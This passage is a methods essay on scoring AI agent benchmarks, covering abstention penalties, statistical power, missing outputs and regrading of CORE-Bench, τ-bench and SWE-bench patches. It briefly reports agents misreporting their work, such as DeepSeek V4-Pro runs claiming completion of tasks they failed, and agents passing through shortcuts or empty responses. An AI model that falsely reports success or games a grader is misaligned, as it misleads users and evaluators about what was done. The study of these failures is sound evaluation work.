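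Strict accuracy scores both wrong and missing answers as zero. Research on selective prediction, which studies systems that can decline to answer when they are unsure, treats them differently. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes such systems by their coverage, the share of inputs they answer, and their selective risk, the error rate on those answers. On an agent benchmark, the nearest equivalents are the applicability rate and 100% minus conditional accuracy.

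A system whose confidence scores are good predictors of whether its answers are correct can trade applicability for accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained an image classifier that was right on 93.5% of a standard set of small pictures. When it withheld its least confident 21% of answers, its error rate on the rest fell to 0.9%. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage, the share of cases the system answers, so users can choose the balance they want.

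REPRO-Bench gives only one point on such a curve for each agent. To draw a full curve, the benchmark would have to collect a confidence level with each score. The comparison with selective prediction is also loose because agents in REPRO-Bench usually leave no answer when something breaks, rather than weighing the evidence and deciding not to answer.

Strict accuracy gives agents no reason to withhold answers. Sethi (2026) points out in *Consistency Is Not Correction* that withholding answers can never raise the number that are correct. If CORE-Agent had withheld all 28 of its wrong answers, its conditional accuracy would have risen to 100%, but its accuracy would have stayed at 21.4%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice when a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero. Nine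 of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring for their main result.

Their alternative is to state a confidence target, t, in the task prompt. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If an agent's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A target of 50% makes the penalty one point, and a target of 90% makes it nine. For REPRO-Bench, a target of 25% is a natural starting point. The penalty is then a third of a point, and random guesses earn nothing on average.

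| Agent or strategy | Correct | Wrong | Points with no penalty | Penalty of 1/3 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperRepro | 50 | 62 | 50 | 29.3 | −12 |
| Always answering 4 | 48 | 64 | 48 | 26.7 | −16 |
| REPRO-Agent | 41 | 63 | 41 | 20.0 | −22 |
| CORE-Agent plus 60 random guesses | 39 | 73 | 39 | 14.7 | −34 |
| CORE-Agent | 24 | 28 | 24 | 14.7 | −4 |
| AutoGPT | 23 | 45 | 23 | 8.0 | −22 |
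| SWE-Agent, adjusted | 12 | 10 | 12 | 8.7 | 2 |

With the smaller penalty, adding random guesses to CORE-Agent's answers no longer helps it. REPRO-Agent stays ahead by about five points, which is some evidence that it did more than guess. With a penalty of one point, every agent except SWE-Agent scores lower than an agent that never answers. These figures illustrate the scoring rules but don't show what the agents would have scored under them, because an agent that knew about the penalty might have answered less often.

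Whether a benchmark should penalise a wrong answer or score it zero depends on how much harm the answer would do. If a journal would delay a paper or question its authors because of a 1, a false 1 does more harm than no verdict, and the benchmark should penalise it. The case for a penalty is weaker when wrong answers are easy to catch. For instance, a programmer who runs a full set of tests on every patch loses little more from a bad patch than from no patch.

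A penalty also requires a way to abstain. REPRO-Bench accepts only the scores 1 to 4, so an agent can abstain only by leaving an invalid file. Agents may also misjudge when to abstain. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should complete and one it should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the tasks to complete than on the tasks to decline.

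The harm from a wrong answer is hard to quantify in many applications, so Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer to report risk and coverage separately. A benchmark can do the same by publishing how many answers were correct, wrong and missing. Readers can then apply whatever penalty fits their use.

### What 112 tasks can show

Conditional accuracy is even more uncertain than accuracy because it leaves out the tasks without a valid answer, which makes the sample smaller. The 95% intervals for conditional accuracy are 35% to 73% for SWE-Agent, 33% to 59% for CORE-Agent and 24% to 46% for AutoGPT. These intervals overlap, so the new ranking by conditional accuracy is no more certain than the old one by accuracy, even before allowing for selection.

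When two agents attempt the same tasks, a paired test is more sensitive than a comparison of two separate intervals. It ignores the tasks on which both agents succeeded or both failed, and checks whether the rest favour one agent more than chance would explain. If all m of the remaining tasks favour the same agent, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)^m, which first falls below 5% when m is 6. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) therefore puts the smallest accuracy gap that the test can detect on n tasks at 6/n.

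In practice, each agent usually solves some tasks that the other doesn't, and the gap has to be larger. Srinivasan and Menzies used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how large a true gap has to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest detectable gap (6/n) | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 points | 24.9 points |
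| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 points | 20.7 points |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 165 | 3.6 points | 13.3 points |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |

For REPRO-Bench's 112 tasks, the smallest detectable gap is 5.4 points, or six papers. PaperRepro's lead of nine papers over REPRO-Agent would pass the test only if REPRO-Agent was right on no more than four papers that PaperRepro got wrong. That would be a very high level of agreement for two agents with such different designs. REPRO-Agent's lead of 17 papers over CORE-Agent passes even in the least favourable case, where the two agents never got the same paper right, so that difference is unlikely to be luck.

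The calculation also works in reverse, to find how many tasks a comparison needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a standard formula for this and finds that 11 of 40 pairwise rankings on a public leaderboard were based on too few questions. If exactly one of two agents is right on 30% of papers, a benchmark would need about 360 papers to have an 80% chance of confirming an 8-point gap. It would need nearly 30,000 to have the same chance of confirming a gap as small as CORE-Agent's one-paper lead over AutoGPT.

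Running each agent several times on the same tasks is often easier than finding new tasks, and it reduces the effect of luck in any single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between repeated runs of a benchmark. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent by the usual formula, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

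Repeated runs can't make up for a small set of tasks, however. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming in a game engine, made 16 attempts per model at each of its 84 tasks. The smallest true gap it could reliably detect between a typical pair of models was still 9.2 points, because different tasks are hard for different models. More runs of REPRO-Bench would give a better estimate of how well each agent does on these 112 papers, but a better estimate of how well it does on other papers would require adding papers to the benchmark.

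## How different benchmarks count runs without a usable output

On REPRO-Bench, a run counts towards the applicability rate if it leaves a correctly named and formatted file in the right folder. Other benchmarks report similar measures, but they define a usable output differently and exclude different runs from the total. As a result, the same model can fail to produce an output in about 1% of runs on one benchmark and in more than a third on another.

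### What counts as an output

Several benchmarks released in 2023 and 2024 report a valid-output rate next to their main score. SWE-bench and SWT-Bench require a patch (a file of changes to existing code). ScienceAgentBench requires a program, MLE-bench a file of predictions for a machine-learning competition, and AssistantBench a short answer to a question.

| Benchmark | Measure | What a run needs in order to count |
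|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Share of patches that apply | A patch that fits the existing code |
| SWT-Bench | Applicability | A well-formed patch, containing tests, that fits the existing code |
| ScienceAgentBench | Valid execution rate | A program that runs without errors and saves its output under the right name |
| MLE-bench | Valid submissions | A predictions file that passes the competition's format check |
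| AssistantBench | Answer rate | Any answer |

A patch can apply cleanly to the existing code and still crash the software, so checking that a patch applies is an easier test than checking that a program runs to the end. AssistantBench also has a measure called precision, which is the same as conditional accuracy because it covers only the questions that the agent answered.

AgentBench, from 2023, classifies runs by how they ended: completed, context limit exceeded, invalid format, invalid action, or turn limit exceeded. Its format failures occur in the moves an agent makes during a run, so an agent can fail this way long before it has anything to submit.

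Suppose an agent has to write a program for each of 100 tasks. It produces a file in 90 runs, the file is readable code in 80, the code runs to the end in 65, and the result is right in 40. Accuracy is 40% however the benchmark defines a valid output. But the valid-output rate is 90%, 80% or 65%, and conditional accuracy is 44%, 50% or 62%, depending on whether a valid output has to be a file, readable code or code that runs to the end.

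Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much the tasks matter too. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gave agents microscope images from 16 published biology studies and asked for specific files, such as a table of cell positions. Each agent attempted each task three times, and a run without the required files scored zero. Across 13 combinations of model and scaffold, 85% to 100% of runs delivered a required file.

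Delivering files was a poor indicator of quality. CopilotJ, an agent built for biological images, delivered files in all 48 of its runs but had the lowest average score, 0.50 out of 1. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model also delivered files in every run, but nine of its runs scored below 0.1. In all nine, the agent claimed in its closing message that it had completed the task.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used real requests, taking the first message and any attached files from 178 sessions on a service for scientists. Each request was run once with each of nine models. Of the 1,602 runs, 767 (47.9%) ended with no output file. The rate ranged from 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 74.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

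Many of the runs that left no file weren't failures, because the user needed only a written reply. Three language models graded every run and could mark the quality of its files as not applicable, which they did in 35.6% of judgments. Even if all of those judgments were of runs with no file, about 12% of all judgments would still be of runs that left no file when the request called for one. The graders reported missing files in 22.6% of judgments, which can include runs that delivered only some of the files. So probably between 12% and 23% of runs delivered none of the needed files, well below the 47.9% that left no file.

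Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. On K-Bench, it had the highest average score but left no file in 37.1% of runs. On BIABench, six agents using the same model failed to deliver in only four of 282 scored runs, or 1.4%. The scaffolds also differed, but the most likely reason for the gap is that BIABench's instructions specify the files, while many K-Bench users didn't ask for a file.

### Which runs stay in the denominator

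If an agent solves C of N tasks and the operator leaves E failed runs out of the total, accuracy rises from C/N to C/(N − E). Whether leaving them out is fair depends on why they failed.

In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures caused by the agent from other failures. Agents have eight hours to make a scientific program run faster, and the score is the share of running time saved, averaged over 32 tasks. If the API or the test infrastructure breaks a run, the researchers don't score it and run a replacement. If the agent's program uses up the machine's memory, produces wrong output or runs out of time, they keep the result.

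The rule affects many runs, though a table of scores alone would not show how many. Eight agents tested on the benchmark's first version had 768 scored runs. API failures ended another 215, and infrastructure problems ended 126.

Replacing a broken run is usually better than leaving it out, because long runs make more API requests and so are more likely to break. If each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the run, a run with 50 requests has a 95% chance of finishing (0.999^50), but a run with 500 requests has only a 61% chance. Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks with 50 requests each and 50 long tasks with 500 requests each, and an agent solves 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones when nothing breaks. Its accuracy without any breakdowns would be 50%. Leaving out the broken runs would raise that to about 57%, because most of the missing runs would be on long tasks.

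| Rule for broken runs | Expected correct answers | Runs counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 44.1 | 100 | 44.1% |
| Leave them out | 44.1 | 77.9 | 56.6% |
| Replace them until each task has a finished run | 50.0 | 100 | 50.0% |

Leaving out the runs without a usable output raises this agent's score because most of those runs were on tasks it would have failed anyway. The example is plausible, since agents with recorded usage averaged between 254 and 967 steps per task on the first version of Accelerate Bench.

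An operator who can decide when to replace a run could keep repeating it until the agent succeeds, so Liu and colleagues choose the replacement in advance and use its result whatever it is. On the first version, some replacements continued the interrupted session with a new eight-hour limit, which could give the agent more than eight hours in total. This happened in ten of an earlier set of 91 such continuations.

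The three benchmarks differ most in how they treat runs that a provider's safety system stops:

| What happened | Accelerate Bench | BIABench | K-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or infrastructure failure | Replaced | Infrastructure failures retried once, then left out | Runs that ended in an error kept, with no retries |
| Time or context limit reached | Scored | Scored on the files saved so far | Scored |
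| Safety refusal | Scored as a failure | Left out | Task dropped for every model |

On Accelerate Bench, the safety system stopped three runs by Claude Opus 5.5 because it flagged cybersecurity or biology content. Opus 5.5 scored 59.4% with those runs counted as zeros and 65.6% on its other 29 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the table with 67.4% on all 32 tasks, so its lead over Opus 5.5 appears to shrink from 8.0 points to 1.8 when the stopped runs are excluded.

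That smaller lead comes from comparing scores on different sets of tasks. Liu and colleagues also calculate that Opus 5.5 would score 65.2% if Sonnet 5.5's results were used for the three stopped runs. This implies that Sonnet 5.5 averaged about 62% on those three tasks and 68% on the rest. On the 29 tasks that both models could attempt, its lead was therefore about 2.4 points.

Scoring a refused request as zero is reasonable for someone choosing a service, since the request produces nothing. It is less useful for judging how well the model can speed up code. The test set-up also mattered, because Claude Code normally hands flagged requests to an older Claude model, but the researchers' software sent every request to the model under test. The researchers published both figures, so readers can choose between them.

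Leaving out refusals on BIABench raises the reported delivery rate and changes the ranking. Safety filters blocked Claude Code and Codex, both running GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three attempts at a task about the virus that causes COVID-19. Each agent delivered files in 45 of 48 runs, but Pan and colleagues list the delivery rate as 100%. Claude Code's average score of 0.65 with GPT-5.6 Sol also covers only the other 15 tasks. Counting the blocked task as zero would lower it to 0.61, below its 0.63 with Opus 5.

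Brueckner and colleagues dropped 22 of their original 200 sessions because at least one model had refused the request, so all models were compared on the same tasks. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't help a scientist whose work often triggers refusals choose a model.

It is sometimes unclear who is responsible for a failure. In nine BIABench runs, a scaffold called DeepSeek Harness sent a request whose images exceeded the provider's size limit. Pan and colleagues excluded those runs and repeated the task. The runs could also have been counted as failures, because the scaffold is part of the agent and a user would have met the same error. Accelerate Bench, by contrast, gives no second attempt to an agent that exceeds its model's limit on text.

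*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) uses a stricter rule. After the agent finishes, the grading software removes or restores any files that would get in the way of the hidden tests, then adds the tests as a patch. If the patch still can't be applied, or the test program finds no tests to run, the agent fails the task. This rule depends on whether the grader's patch applies, whereas SWE-bench's measure concerns the agent's patch. An agent could therefore fix the software correctly and score zero because of a stray file. However, the rule also prevents an agent from passing when the test program finds no tests and reports success.

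Leaving out runs that reached a limit is harder to justify. On K-Bench, 258 runs were cut short, mostly because the agent had filled its context window, the maximum amount of text that its model can process at once. A majority of the graders judged 40.1% of all runs fully successful, but none of those that were cut short. Excluding the shortened runs would raise the success rate to 47.8%. This would mostly benefit weak models. Nemotron 3 Ultra had 64.6% of its runs cut short and Muse Spark 1.2 had 52.8%, compared with at most 3.9% for each of the top four models. A larger context window wouldn't necessarily have helped, because Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same size window as Muse Spark 1.2 and none of its runs were cut short.

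Readers can adjust for these choices only if the operator publishes how many runs ended in each way. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports 84,600 attempts at everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant. An attempt counts as not passing if the grader finds a requirement ambiguous and no other requirement fails. The exported data don't separate retries, infrastructure errors and missing grader files. Archived records reproduce the pass rates for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and scaffold, but the other 15 rates can't be checked without the final list of accepted runs.

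### What an output check can add

A scaffold can also catch a missing or malformed file before the run ends. Siegel and colleagues added such a check when they turned AutoGPT into CORE-Agent. With GPT-4o, accuracy on the 45 test tasks at CORE-Bench's easy level rose from 35.6% to 60.0%, a gain of 11 tasks. They ran AutoGPT only once and averaged CORE-Agent's results over three runs, but the gain is probably too large to be luck.

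But CORE-Agent also had new hints in its prompt. On the easy level, they told it to:

- extract text from PDFs with a particular program
- convert web pages to PDFs or images before reading them
- list the whole results folder and examine the five most relevant files before asking a model to interpret an image.

The entire task on this level is to find the right value in existing results, so these hints could easily have produced much of the improvement. They came from failures on a separate set of 45 papers, so they probably helped with more than quirks of the test papers.

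AutoGPT's applicability rate would have put an upper limit on the check's effect, because a check can only help in runs that would otherwise end without a valid file. If AutoGPT had left a valid file in 80% of its runs, for example, the check could have added at most 20 points, and the hints would have to account for some of the 24-point gain. To measure each effect properly, researchers would need to test four versions of the agent: unchanged, with the check, with the hints, and with both.

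A check does not guarantee an output either. Hu and colleagues found that CORE-Agent produced valid files less often than AutoGPT on REPRO-Bench. If a run reaches its cost cap while the agent is still installing software, there may be no output to check.

### How often format failures happen now

By 2026, agents rarely failed CORE-Bench because of the format of their answers. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, examined 390 runs on a corrected version of its hard level. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 in four scaffolds, and 56 runs failed. A language model helped to identify the main cause of each failure:

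| Main cause | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Timeout after repeated failed fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Timeout because a process was slow | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Software dependency failure | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Relied on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
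| Rounding or precision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Format mismatch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 56 |

Only one failure was a format mismatch, though the two rounding errors arguably count too. The researchers had also made the grader accept more ways of writing an answer, which would have removed some format failures before the count. Even so, format errors were much less common than in 2024, when they were common enough for Siegel and colleagues to build a check for them.

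Timeouts caused 17 failures, and in seven more the agent gave up. Adding the one format mismatch gives 25 of the 390 runs, or 6.4%. This is probably close to the upper limit for runs without a usable answer, unless some of the dependency failures also lacked one. Failures are hard to compare between scaffolds because CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the others had 45 minutes. With the shorter limit, CORE-Agent might have had more timeouts and fewer wrong answers.

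Some of the runs that timed out had nearly succeeded. In one, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 diagnosed and repaired a software fault and calculated the correct value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the system collected the answer. In another, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 derived the right answer from intermediate data but didn't finish in time.

The BIABench results are similar. Excluding refusals, 22 of 617 runs (3.6%) across the 13 combinations ended without a required file. Seventeen of those runs came from the four combinations that used Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 or DeepSeek V4-Flash. Missing files are now rare for leading models when the instructions specify the output, but a comparison that includes cheaper models still needs to report them.

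K-Bench's much higher rate doesn't contradict this, since its requests often left the form of the answer open. But missing files were a real problem in its shortened runs, where graders reported them in 65% of assessments. Reaching a limit is still one of the main reasons agents fail to produce a usable output.

An agent can also produce a readable answer and fail because it left out something the user asked for. In one ShellBench task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant and name the files that supported its choice. Out of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. Koc and colleagues present this task as an example, so it doesn't show how common such failures are across the benchmark. But it shows that many runs can fail to follow instructions about the answer even when the rate of valid files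 is high.

Brueckner and colleagues recommend that scaffolds check that the promised files exist before marking a run complete. They also recommend saving intermediate work during a run in case it reaches a limit. BIABench offers some support for this, because its grader scores whatever files exist when time runs out. With Kimi K2.6 in DeepSeek Harness, about ten of 48 runs reached the time limit but only three of the 48 left no required file, so at least seven of the runs that timed out had already saved something to grade.

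## Regrading studies: strict and adjusted scores

Researchers sometimes regrade a benchmark by applying a new rule to agents' existing outputs. Hu and colleagues regraded SWE-Agent on REPRO-Bench by accepting its misplaced files, which raised its accuracy from 1.8% to 10.7%. On other benchmarks, regrading has changed scores because of rounding, wording or a grader that never ran. These changes can be larger than the gaps between agents, so readers need to know whether a regrade relaxed a rule the agent broke or corrected a grader's mistake.

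### The case for strict scores

For REPRO-Bench, Hu and colleagues ask for one file with a fixed name and format in a fixed folder, so that the results are consistent enough for large-scale data collection. If a journal ran an agent on every accepted paper and collected the scores automatically, an employee would have to look for each misplaced file.

The rule takes one sentence to state, and AutoGPT and CORE-Agent followed it whenever they produced a correctly named and formatted file. An agent that loses track of such a simple instruction during a long run may also neglect more important ones, such as leaving the original data unchanged.

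The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues based partly on a review of 17 widely used benchmarks, supports the strict view. It recommends accepting equivalent wordings of a text answer but not answers that break a stated format rule. By the same reasoning, if the prompt names a folder, a file in another folder is not an equivalent answer.

Strict scoring also leaves less room for bias, because a program can apply the same rule to every agent and nobody has to decide which mistakes to forgive after seeing the results.

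### The case for adjusted scores

REPRO-Bench is meant to measure how well agents judge papers, and a score of 4 is the same judgement whichever folder the agent saves it in. Under the strict rule, SWE-Agent has only two usable answers, too few to analyse which tasks are hard for it. Hu and colleagues therefore used the adjusted values to compare results across scores and programming languages.

SWE-Agent's scaffold probably contributed to the mistake, since the other two agents also used GPT-4o and misplaced no files. Hu and colleagues had to adapt each agent to the benchmark, and a slightly different adaptation might have avoided the problem. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-4o can assess papers learns little from an error that one line of code might fix. The strict score is still the right one for someone who plans to use SWE-Agent as it is.

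Sometimes an agent's instructions conflict. AssistantBench's prompt tells the agent to return a blank answer if it can't find the information, but Kapoor and colleagues found that their scaffold told the agent to return an answer and set a separate entry to "false". Some models returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the grader treated as an answer. This lowered both accuracy and precision, AssistantBench's name for conditional accuracy.

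Conflicts like this may explain some of the instruction violations that Kapoor and colleagues found in over 60% of failed runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, but they don't report how many violations had this cause. Not every run would have passed without the violation, because the content may also have been wrong, as it was in half of SWE-Agent's misplaced files. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to calculate an adjusted score.

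If a benchmark can publish only one score, it should be the strict one, as long as the prompt states the rules clearly. That score is closest to what a user would get. This doesn't apply if the grader is wrong, because the strict score then doesn't measure compliance with the stated rules.

### Regrades that raised scores

The best-documented case is CORE-Bench Hard, the hardest level of CORE-Bench. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The automatic grader had given this agent 78%, but its score rose to 95% after the team checked its answers by hand. Nicholas Carlini, who had submitted the agent, pointed out the grading errors. The team marked the agent's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task, whose code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

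Some of the errors came from the 95% prediction interval that the grader uses to allow for chance. According to code that Nadgir and colleagues published, the interval for three manual runs is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the three results and t is about 4.30. If the manual runs gave 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, the grader would accept anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. If all three gave 0.81, s would be zero and the grader would accept only 0.81. An agent that reported 0.8100000001 because of a tiny difference in how its computer handled decimals would be marked wrong. The team found that the grader had penalised tiny differences like this in some tasks whose results never varied.

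The task counts don't add up as described. A score of 77.8% is 35 out of 45 tasks, and 95.5% is 42 out of 44, but 35 plus eight is 43, not 42. The totals would fit if the removed task had counted as a success, or if one of the eight had already passed. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion, but a list of old and new grades for each task would resolve it.

The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually checked score only for this agent, which is a bigger problem for comparisons. The next entry, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, has 62.2% from the automatic grader. That is 33 points below this agent's manually checked 95.5%, but 16 points, or seven tasks, below its score from the automatic grader. If Sonnet 4.5 had lost all eight regraded tasks to the same errors, its corrected score would be about 82% and the gap would be 14 points.

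The regrade started with the strongest agent, Opus 4.5, because it often found valid methods that the benchmark's makers hadn't expected. The agents available when CORE-Bench came out rarely got far enough for the grader to reject a correct answer. Weaker agents would probably gain less from a regrade, but the only way to know how much less is to check their answers.

Nadgir and colleagues later made a fuller review for a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1. They used a language model to search the logs of successful and failed runs, and also read logs themselves. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts:

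| Problem | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading error | 7 | The grader accepts a rounded value from a figure but not the unrounded value in a text file |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The code needs a dataset that is no longer online |
| Unclear or mistaken question | 3 | The question asks for accuracy on a test set without naming the set |
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the reference answer is the lowest |
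| Shortcut | 20 | The agent can count rows in an existing file without running the paper's code |

Four tasks had both an error and a shortcut, so the problems affected 31 of the original 45 tasks. The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10, which left 39 in the benchmark.

The errors mostly made scores too low, but the shortcuts could make them too high. The December regrade dealt mainly with correct answers that the grader had rejected, so it could not measure how many accepted answers came from shortcuts. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% on v1.1, lower than its regraded 95.5%, but the two sets of tasks differ too much to attribute the drop to shortcuts. The v1.1 results still support the broader conclusion that leading agents had nearly solved the benchmark, since the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%.

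A task can also break after a benchmark's release. On OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, some graders look for particular elements on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. They estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the loss could be that large only if UI-TARS would have solved all of them, and an agent that would have solved fewer would have lost less.

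Sometimes the grader doesn't run at all. In the airline section of τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, and the grader checks the booking database when the conversation formally ends. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and exited without formally ending the conversation. The grader graded 51% of that scaffold's runs, and the software stored the rest as failures. It graded 98% of runs with Tool-Calling, a scaffold built for the benchmark.

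Liu graded the missing runs under the benchmark's own rule. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap between the two scaffolds disappeared. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning but left the published scores unchanged.

### Checks that lowered scores

Part of the general-purpose scaffold's new score is weak evidence of its ability, because most of the gain came from tasks that require only reading the database. The grader passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose less, from 28% to 33%. In all 23 newly passed runs on those tasks, the agent had made the required change.

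Zhu and colleagues had already identified this weakness. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks, so it scores 38%, higher than the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. Empty responses would fail under a valid-output rule that required the agent to tell the customer the request was impossible.

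The checklist's other tests found several benchmarks whose graders were too lenient:

| Benchmark | Weakness in the grader | Effect on measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (GPU code) | It varies the numbers in test inputs but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (web tasks) | It accepts irrelevant extra text and some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
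| CVE-Bench (website attacks) | For one type of attack, it checks that a command appears in the log, not that it ran | 32.5% too high |

A stricter check can also use a different standard of success, such as human review instead of automatic tests. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

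Only one of the four passing patches had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original tasks had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours, so even an unmergeable patch might save time. Four patches are too few for a reliable rate, and the reviewers were METR's researchers, not the projects' maintainers.

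METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

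On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that the projects would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency among reviewers.

METR also relaxed some rules, which favoured the agents. It removed leftover debugging files before the review because the agents had no instruction to delete them, and it asked maintainers to ignore missing tests. Ignoring missing tests may have mattered a lot, since every passing patch in the 2025 study lacked adequate tests.

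Many of the rejections concerned style or project standards, which the automatic tests don't measure. METR doesn't treat the results as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write code that maintainers are more likely to accept.

METR also had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, to see whether the tests had rejected good ones. They found valid patches for only one issue. The tests on SWE-bench Verified seem to have been too lenient much more often than too strict, at least by the maintainers' standard. On CORE-Bench Hard, the December regrade found eight tasks on which the grader had been too strict. Neither result necessarily applies to other benchmarks.

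### Rules for a fair adjustment

To adjust scores fairly, researchers need to write down a rule before they see how it changes the ranking. Nadgir and colleagues give an example in their corrections to CORE-Bench. If the agent's method and calculation were right but the grader rejected the answer, they edited the task or the grading. If the agent took the answer from an existing file and the grader accepted it, they removed the task. If the agent ran only the part of the code it needed and calculated the right answer, they kept the grade.

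Writing the rule first matters because some cases have no clear answer. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark for building data pipelines, reviewers checked a sample of 50 data columns. They agreed closely on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, with a kappa of 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Agreement fell to 0.76 when they had to choose the exact type of error from 14 categories. One difficult distinction was between an unclear instruction and a clear one that allowed several forms of answer. The benchmark's makers corrected the cases that allowed several forms but not the unclear instructions, so the choice of category could change a score.

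The adjustment must also cover every agent's successes and failures. The ELT-Bench audit examined only the failed tasks of SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because each full run takes several days and costs hundreds of dollars. Other agents may fail on different tasks and encounter errors that the audit missed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) covers more agents and five benchmarks, but all 150 runs it audited had failing grades. Its results can therefore be used to estimate how often graders reject good work, but not how often they accept bad work.

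Checking only failures pushes the corrected score in one direction. Suppose that an agent's measured accuracy is p, that a share a of its failures should have passed, and that a share b of its successes should have failed. Its corrected accuracy is

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a.

If p is 60% and both error rates are 10%, the corrected accuracy is 58%. A researcher who checked only the failures would report 64%, raising the agent's score by four points when it should fall by two.

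*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) shows a similar bias in an audit of agents' answers to questions about a set of documents. A regrade that accepted more wordings changed 46 results, all from wrong to right, because accepting more wordings can't make a right answer wrong. A separate check of 25 sampled results found no wrongly accepted answers, but the sample was so small that the true error rate could still be as high as about 13%.

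The auditors used an automatic process to review rejected answers. It made 34 upgrades, four of which people later judged unwarranted.

Graders can limit this bias by deciding which outputs to accept without looking at the right answer. For a misplaced file, they can check the name and format before comparing the score with the reference. Hu and colleagues seem to have done something like this for SWE-Agent, because they accepted ten wrong files as well as ten right ones. Accepting only the right ones would have left SWE-Agent's adjusted accuracy at 10.7%, but it would have lowered its adjusted applicability from 19.6% to 10.7% and raised its conditional accuracy from 55% to 100%.

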